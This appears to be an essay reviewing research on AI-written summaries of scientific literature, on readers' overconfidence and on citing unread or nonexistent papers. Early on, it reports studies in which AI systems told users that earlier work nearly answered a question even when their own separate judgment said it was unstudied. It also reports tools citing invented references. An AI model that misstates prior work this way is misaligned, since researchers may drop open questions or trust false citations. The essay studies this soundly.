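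Six leading systems each answered questions in the ordinary way and, in a fresh session with the same papers, judged yes or no whether each question had been studied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of its other answers, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having already covered most of it. The gap between the two rates was 90 percentage points for Astra and between 30 and 62 for the other five systems.

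In one case, GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. It answered "Yes—substantially", although it said the exact setting might still be open. Asked separately, it answered no and put the probability that an earlier study existed at 30%. The paper it had cited tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

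Zyskind also checked the systems' claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question, meaning that it differed in at most one core part, such as the method or the outcome. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong. The systems rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, so they could catch most of the mistakes they had made while writing the answer.

In a comparison of 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers. The systems were much clearer when a question had been studied. When they had the paper that answered it, their answers stated this plainly in 88–100% of cases.

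Zyskind corrected this with a fairly simple template. Each answer gave the system's separate judgment first, then used the system's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper left unanswered. This raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. Only asking the systems to begin with their judgment helped much less, because they went on to overstate the earlier work. It raised the average across all six from 52% to 63% when they worked from the same papers. Specific questions about each paper worked well here, although a general request for accuracy had backfired on the models of early 2025.

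Most of the questions concerned machine learning, so the study is more relevant to AI safety than the medical evidence is. However, AI models labeled the answers, and Astra itself graded how much each paper covered. When Zyskind left out Astra's answers, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. The study also tested answers about earlier work, and a system that overstates a paper's relevance to a new question may still summarize that paper accurately.

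### Choosing what to read

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in meteorology. The study used 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Researchers had already classified the articles by hand, finding that 18 discussed the plume substantially and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

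Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all the articles to three AI tools: Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM. Each tool identified the 18 substantial articles, but also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. At the lower rate, about one in three articles on the tool's list would be worth reading for this purpose, and at the higher rate, about one in five.

The tools also wrote reviews of the whole collection, and two experts scored them without knowing which tool had written each one. The experts found the reviews largely accurate but not very insightful. A review can report each paper correctly without making the subject easier to understand, which is similar to how a digest differs from a distillation.

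When they had to find the 102 articles themselves, five tools together found only 57. Codex found 42 on its own without a university library login and 82 with one, so paywalls and other access barriers explain much of the failure. These barriers should matter less in AI safety, where researchers post much of their work on free preprint servers and forums.

These errors weaken the case that summaries are safe for deciding which papers to read, since readers rarely check the papers they skip. The mistakes Al Kalbani and colleagues found mostly waste time, because someone who opens an irrelevant article soon notices. Those Zyskind found are harder to catch, because a researcher who hears that earlier papers have nearly answered a question may drop it without reading them and never learn that they left it unanswered.

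The slogan "AI systems will seek power" could mislead a researcher in the same way. Someone who wants to know whether power-seeking agents would disempower others might assume that Turner and colleagues had settled the question, and move on. In the paper, they list that question among the things they "do not yet formally understand".

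## Do summaries make readers overconfident, and do researchers cite papers they have not read?

Warnings about summaries tend to combine three claims: that people who rely on summaries know less, overestimate how much they know, and cite work they have not read. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone might learn little from a digest and be aware of it, or cite a paper correctly after reading only a colleague's account. Nearly all the evidence below comes from outside AI safety.

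### Do people learn less from summaries?

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic from either an AI system or ordinary web search, then wrote advice for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, according to *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026).

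The AI users spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. Melumad and Yun also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know which tool the writer had used. These readers rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy (Price, 2025, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*).

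To test whether the web pages had simply contained more information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary links and others saw Google's AI Overview. The summary readers still did worse. Adding live links to an AI summary did not help either. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look at the sources. This is discouraging for digest writers who hope a link under each item will send readers to the original.

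However, the evidence of shallower knowledge comes mainly from the participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. Someone who puts less effort into writing advice may know more than they include. *Search or Chat?*, a more recent comparison of the two ways of learning, notes that most studies of learning with chatbots rely mainly on self-reports.

The AI users also finished sooner, and a researcher could spend the time saved on another paper. Melumad and Yun compared a summary with a set of links, not with a single paper, so their results are more relevant to someone who asks an AI system for an overview of a subject than to someone who reads one paragraph about one paper. The participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had less reason to investigate thoroughly than a researcher whose project depends on the answer.

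The AI users also felt that they had learned less, so they seem to have noticed that they were missing something. If summaries gave people an illusion of understanding, as Shah wondered about his own newsletter, we would expect the AI users to feel at least as well informed as the people who had searched. They may still have been overconfident. Someone who rates their knowledge at 5 when it deserves a 3 is overconfident, even if the person who searched gives a rating of 6.

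### Do readers become overconfident?

The better evidence for overconfidence comes from research on the *easiness effect*, people's tendency to trust science more, and their own judgment of it more, when it is simplified. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues tested this effect in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). According to *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017), they asked 73 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a health claim was true, such as the claim that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. For each of four claims, participants read a published article from either the popular press or a source for medical experts.

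People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, were more confident in their own judgment of them, and were less inclined to consult an expert. But the expert articles were also digests that summarized peer-reviewed papers, though they kept some of the technical detail. The experiment therefore shows a difference between two kinds of summary, and the more technical kind is closer to what an AI safety researcher would usually read.

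In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) looked for the same effect in short animated videos. They showed 179 students four videos about psychology studies. The narration was either the original scientific abstract or a plain language summary, which explains a study without jargon. After each video, the students rated four statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 7 (totally agree).

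| Statement | Plain summary | Scientific abstract | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| I find this summary comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | g = 0.67 |
| I find it trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | ηp² = 0.072 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | ηp² = 0.028 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | ηp² = 0.010 (not significant) |

The first effect size, g, measures the gap in standard deviations, and 0.67 is a medium to large difference. Each ηp² is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of video accounts for, after excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors. For confidence in evaluating the study, that share is small, at just under 3%.

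Defenders of distillation can cite this result as evidence that simpler explanations made the research easier to follow, while critics can cite it as evidence that they also made people readier to judge research they were not qualified to judge. Salzmann and colleagues think the extra trust may be beneficial if the research is sound and the simplification accurate. The danger is greater when a summary overgeneralizes, because readers then put more trust in a claim that is broader than the evidence supports. AI summaries of medical papers often overgeneralized in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

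It is less clear that anyone in the experiment was *over*confident. Even the students who saw plain summaries rated their ability to evaluate the study below the middle of the scale. All the measures, including comprehension, were self-ratings, so we don't know whether the students' confidence exceeded their understanding. Bredbenner and Simon (2019) tested comprehension with questions in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, using summaries of two *Nature* papers and 538 participants. People, including those with scientific careers, understood the plain summaries and videos better than the published abstracts and also thought they had understood them better, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

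But understanding a summary doesn't equip someone to judge whether it is true. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. The easy versions of their texts differed from the technical ones only in using familiar words instead of jargon and abbreviations in the supporting argument. When a text supported the students' belief, the easy version raised trust in their own judgment from 3.51 to 4.56 on a seven-point scale and lowered their desire to consult an expert from 4.86 to 3.88. When a text contradicted it, the easy version made no significant difference to either.

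Across all the texts, ease accounted for about 15% of the variation in students' trust in their own judgment (ηp² = 0.149), far more than in the video experiment, although the sample was small. If this holds for AI safety, a clear digest is most likely to make readers overconfident when it tells them what they already believe. Shah's newsletter carried this risk in 2021 because he chose papers partly for their fit with his own understanding of alignment, which many of his subscribers presumably shared.

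Warning people has not worked well. Before the research videos, Salzmann and colleagues showed some students a four-and-a-half-minute film that explained the easiness effect, its causes and how to counteract it. The film had no significant effect on any measure, and confidence in evaluating the studies averaged 3.26 with it and 3.33 without it. In earlier experiments, telling readers that a particular text's claim was controversial, or that its topic was more complex than it looked, weakened the effect without removing it. A label saying that fact-checkers disputed the content made readers more skeptical, but they still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. A digest writer would probably do better to name the specific doubt about a paper than to remind readers that summaries can mislead.

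None of these participants were researchers in the field they read about. Salzmann and colleagues excluded psychology students because they would have known too much, and Scharrer and colleagues excluded students of climate-related sciences. But Salzmann and colleagues cite a study that found the easiness effect among professional practitioners, so some expertise may not be enough to prevent it. An expert on the internals of AI models may be much more like these students when reading about international treaties on AI.

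The experiments also give little support to the idea that easy summaries stop people from wanting the original. Students who saw plain summaries were about as likely as the others to say they would look for the paper or for more on the topic. In an earlier experiment that Salzmann and colleagues review, people who read plain summaries were more interested in the full article. These are intentions, which take no effort to state, whereas Melumad's participants had live links and showed little interest in following them.

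### Do researchers cite papers they have not read?

Researchers have reason not to admit citing papers they have not read, so Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, looked for evidence in misprinted references. If one author misprints a page number and others repeat the same misprint, the others probably copied the reference from somebody's bibliography. Two authors are unlikely to make the same misprint by chance, because many different misprints are possible.

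Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. They found 196 misprinted references to it but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. At least 151 of the 196 authors had therefore copied the reference from another paper. If we generously assume that the other 45 all read the paper, 23% of the 196 read it.

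Some of those 45 probably introduced a new error while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury also built a model. In it, each new author finds the paper in an existing bibliography, then either reads the original, with probability R, or copies the reference. In both cases there is a small chance of a new misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D different misprints, the model gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D),

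which is about 22% here. A version that allows for the misprints still accumulating gives 17%. Their overall estimate was that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

One objection is that someone may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that this must be rare. Before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. This reply is not very convincing for someone who read the paper years earlier, or who reads a preprint today and pastes in its reference from elsewhere. Simkin and Roychowdhury also counted as a "reader" anyone who had checked the reference against the original or a reliable database. The 20% therefore estimates the share of citing authors who checked the reference, and the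 share who read the paper could be higher or lower.

Simkin and Roychowdhury accepted in *Theory of citing* (2011) that readers are rarer among misprinted citations than among citations in general, so the simple ratio of 45 to 196 is misleading without a model. The sample is also limited to famous papers, because only they collect enough misprints to study, and an author may cite a famous paper to credit an idea learned from a textbook. Other checks on copying disagree widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, also by Simkin and Roychowdhury, discusses one that found that 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book, and another that found copying in six of seven papers.

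Errors in a reference are weak evidence that the cited paper went unread. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a paper about learning through search, cites Melumad and Yun but gives Yun the wrong first name and lists the wrong issue and article number. Whoever wrote the reference evidently did not check it against the article, but may still have read the article.

A more useful question is whether the cited work supports the claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked this for about 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims attributed to a source, usually in the citing author's own words. It found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way, and around 8% seriously misrepresented their source. In one case, authors claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome keep their immediate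 memory span, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome.

The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so AI-written summaries cannot have caused much of the problem. Someone who reads a paper carefully can still misreport it, so these errors do not show how many authors skipped the original. But 5.3% of the quotations were secondary, meaning they cited a work, such as a review article, that was reporting someone else's finding. This is close to what critics fear about digests, because a reader who follows the citation finds a summary instead of the evidence.

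Papers about AI summaries can also contain small errors of this kind. According to Melumad and Yun's abstract, participants "reported developing shallower knowledge". *Search or Chat?* (2026) states that the same participants "developed shallow knowledge". The new wording leaves out that this was the participants' own impression and drops the comparison with web search.

AI researchers have begun to cite papers that do not exist, and so cannot have read them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference that matched no existing work. Most of these papers appeared in 2025, and half came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS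 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

Invented references are still fairly rare in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 of them in 14 papers. One reference credited four prominent scholars with a paper they had not written. But at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Reviewers often miss these references, and in a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

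An invented reference proves that the author failed to check it, but not that the author relied on summaries. Someone who knows the literature well may have let an AI system compile the bibliography. Counts of invented references also miss real papers that authors cite without opening, because those references look the same as references to papers they have read.

### Junior researchers

The Scholarly Kitchen's warning about early-career researchers is a prediction. Nanda's advice to newcomers is based on experience as a mentor in AI safety, not on measurements of what happens to those who ignore it.

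*Relying on LLMs* (2026) studied computer science students, five of whom used language models to condense information, mostly by summarizing papers. Three of them asked for a paper's contributions, methods and results, and one said that language models "can understand an entire paper in just a few seconds". This shows that some students use AI summaries of papers, but not whether they also read the papers or how much they understand.

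A study of junior AI safety researchers could test all three claims together. It might recruit people from mentoring programs and randomly assign each of them to read the original paper, a digest entry, an AI-written summary or a good distillation. They would then explain the main result and its conditions, look for a flaw that the paper's own evidence reveals, and predict their scores. If digest readers expected to answer 8 of 10 questions correctly but got 5, while readers of the original expected 6 and got 6, the digest readers would be overconfident as well as less informed.

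Half of each group should have the same fixed time and the other half should have as long as they like, because a digest might teach less per paper but more per hour. To study citation, the researchers could follow participants for several months, record which papers they opened, and check whether the works they cited supported their claims. The distillation group is important because Olah and Carter's argument implies that a good explanation can teach more than the paper. If that group also found more of the flaws, the usual advice to send beginners straight to the original paper would need to change.
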